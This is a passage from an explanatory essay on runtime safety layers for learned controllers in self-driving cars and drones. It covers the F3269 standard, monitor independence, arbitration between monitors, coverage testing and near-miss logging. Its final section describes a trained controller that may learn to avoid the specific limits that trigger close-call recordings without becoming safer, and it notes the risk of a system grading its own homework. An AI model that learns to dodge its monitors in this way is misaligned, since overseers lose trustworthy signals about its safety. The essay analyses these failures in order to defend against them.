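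The designer chooses which dimensions describe an operating point, and in an open-ended environment those dimensions can omit a hazard. A drone at 50 metres may be well inside a region defined by height and speed and still fly into a kite string. Restricting operation to C protects against recognised limits of the monitor and backup, but not against hazards that the chosen dimensions don't describe.

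The standard requires designers to calculate the region, set thresholds and account for delays, but only recommends that they define an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between controllers. A layer that intervenes far too often could therefore still meet the requirements.

### Stating assumptions, and admitting ignorance

A layer's scope and assumptions are most useful in a form that software can check. In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose contracts between components. A pedestrian detector's contract might list the light levels and delays the detector can tolerate, and require it to report how uncertain each position is and how long the report remains valid. When its assumptions fail, the detector should report "unknown" instead of its best guess.

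On a street full of unfamiliar things, a component that reports what it can't identify will do so often. If a car passes 500 objects per kilometre and labels 1 in 1,000 of them "unknown", it gets such a report every two kilometres. It can't brake hard each time, so it needs milder responses, such as slowing down or leaving more room. Reporting uncertainty also doesn't help when a component is wrong but doesn't flag its output as uncertain. The Cruise taxi's software wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car and acted on that position instead of reporting it as unknown.

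Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models could draft contracts and safety rules for other tools to check. This gives rules some of the breadth of a learned system while keeping the final text readable. However, a tool that finds contradictions in a draft may not detect omissions, such as the lack of any rule about cyclists.

### One picture of the world, or two

The proposal for shared contracts conflicts with the principle of independence. Zheng and colleagues want tests, proofs and monitors to use the same explicit description of the world, with its objects, positions and relations, so that "cyclist" means the same thing in a test as in a monitor's rule. But if the description has no category for a person lying on the road, all three have the same gap.

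Kim and colleagues face the same tension. They want the guardrail to share as little as possible with the controller, but also want the controller to learn not to propose actions that the guardrail rejects. As the retraining example showed, this learning can remove the demands that the safety layer handles well and leave those it doesn't.

A reasonable compromise is to share definitions for most purposes and give at least one monitor a measurement that needs no categories. For example, a lidar can detect that something solid is in the car's path without classifying it. This adds weight and cost, and a snowstorm can still cause both this monitor and those that use the shared definitions to fail. Engineers must also decide what happens when the two channels disagree. If the car brakes whenever either raises an alarm, and each raises one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres at unrelated moments,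 the car brakes needlessly every 500 kilometres on average.

### A layer that nothing can bypass

Kim and colleagues want every command to pass through the guardrail, since a controller that could skip the check would probably skip it at the wrong time. But some rules have legitimate exceptions. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, a layer that strictly enforces traffic law would keep the car stopped, where it might block an ambulance.

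Engineers could add an exception to the traffic rules for police signals, but the car would need a learned model to recognise the officer. That model's output could then override a fixed rule, and if it misclassified a pedestrian in a dark uniform as an officer, the car might drive into crossing traffic. It helps to separate the rules that people can suspend from those they can't. An officer can permit the car to pass a red light but can't shorten its braking distance, so the collision check should stay active even when the traffic-law check is suspended.

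Conflicts also arise between monitors. One may trigger a drone's descent because its battery is failing, while another blocks it because people are below. F3269 requires an arbitrator that selects exactly one response, but leaves the priorities to the designer. Slides by NASA, whose research led to the standard, describe a "moral compass" that decides when safety should come before the mission and when human life should come before the vehicle. With such a ranking, the drone might ditch in a river instead of landing among the crowd. If there is a rowing boat on the river, the ranking is little help because both choices endanger people, and the drone has to estimate which risk is smaller.

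### Frequent updates and limited operation

One stated benefit of F3269 is that developers can change the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable for the layer's own certificate, since a new controller doesn't alter the braking rule. But a new controller does require a new coverage figure, measured by testing the controller and layer together, as Terrosi and colleagues concluded.

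Such a test can be shorter than a full demonstration of safety if it only needs to detect a large drop in coverage. Suppose the layer previously averted harm in 90 per cent of demands and now does so in only 60 per cent. In a test with 100 demands, the chance that it would still avert harm in 80 or more is below 1 in 10,000. If the new controller creates one demand per 10,000 kilometres, the test takes about a million simulated kilometres. That is little for a company like Waymo, which mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but it may be a lot for a small robot maker. The test also can't detect a drop caused by hazards missing from the simulator.

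If a car drives only in conditions from which its backup can recover, it stays on easy roads and its developers discover few new hazards. Waymo argues that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations and supervised tests miss. A company can add one new condition at a time, such as light rain, after confirming that the backup works in it. Passengers are still at risk if conditions change during a trip, for example if light rain turns to ice before the car finds a safe place to stop.

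### Recording close calls

Crashes are too rare to guide most design decisions, so developers can also record near-boundary events, in which the system comes close to a limit without crossing it. For example, a gap of 47 metres would be a near-boundary event if the minimum were 45. These events are much more common than crashes and can reveal that a new controller has started to drive closer to the limit.

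Like the layer's own log, these records leave out hazards that no rule covers, so a car without a rule for cyclists can pass within 10 centimetres of one and record nothing. Waymo therefore searches its driving records with a learned critic, which looks for dangerous, illegal or uncomfortable behaviour whether or not the layer intervened. The company warns that an automated driver without a good critic would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo also builds its driver, simulator and critic from one foundation model, so all three could miss a hazard that the model doesn't recognise. People can partly compensate by reviewing randomly chosen recordings, including many in which the software found nothing unusual.

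Developers will want to train the controller on the close calls they collect. If the number of recorded events then falls, the car may have become safer, or the controller may have learned to avoid the particular limits that trigger a recording. Developers can distinguish these explanations by keeping some kinds of close call out of the training data and checking whether those become rarer too. Training on the excluded events might have prevented an accident, so developers would have to exclude only kinds that are unlikely to lead to serious harm.
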